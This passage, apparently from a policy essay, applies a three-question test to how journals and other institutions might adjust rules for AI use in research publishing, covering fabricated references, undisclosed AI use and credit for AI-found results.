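2. Does the evidence show that the function is failing, and that AI is the reason? If the evidence is thin, the rule-maker can run a small trial with an end date, and decide beforehand which results would end it. A legislature should want stronger evidence than a journal does, because it will find a mistake harder to undo.
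3. Does a local fix reach the failure? If the body that makes the rule also controls the cause, it should adjust its own rule. If the cause lies with other institutions, they need to redesign that part of the system together and can leave the rest alone.

Fabricated references are a failure of accountability, because no author looked up the source. The Lancet audit is good evidence that the problem is growing, and AI is the most likely cause. A journal can address the problem in every paper it publishes by screening all manuscripts before review, without redefining authorship.

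Concealed AI use distorts credit and leaves reviewers without information they need. Disclosure rates are far below any plausible rate of use, and some experimental evidence suggests that people who disclose are trusted less. A journal can require a contribution statement from everyone, which would inform reviewers but would not stop a hiring committee from marking down candidates for using AI. Journals, employers and funders would have to agree on how to read the statements, which they could do without changing copyright or patent law.

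A correct result that no person conceived raises the question of who should get credit. So far the evidence consists of a few striking cases, mostly in mathematics. A single journal could make an exception for such papers for two years, requiring a guarantor who had checked the proof and a statement crediting the AI system with finding it. The editors could then count how many of these papers were submitted and how many needed correcting, check whether the guarantors had answered readers' questions, and use the results to decide whether to keep the exception.
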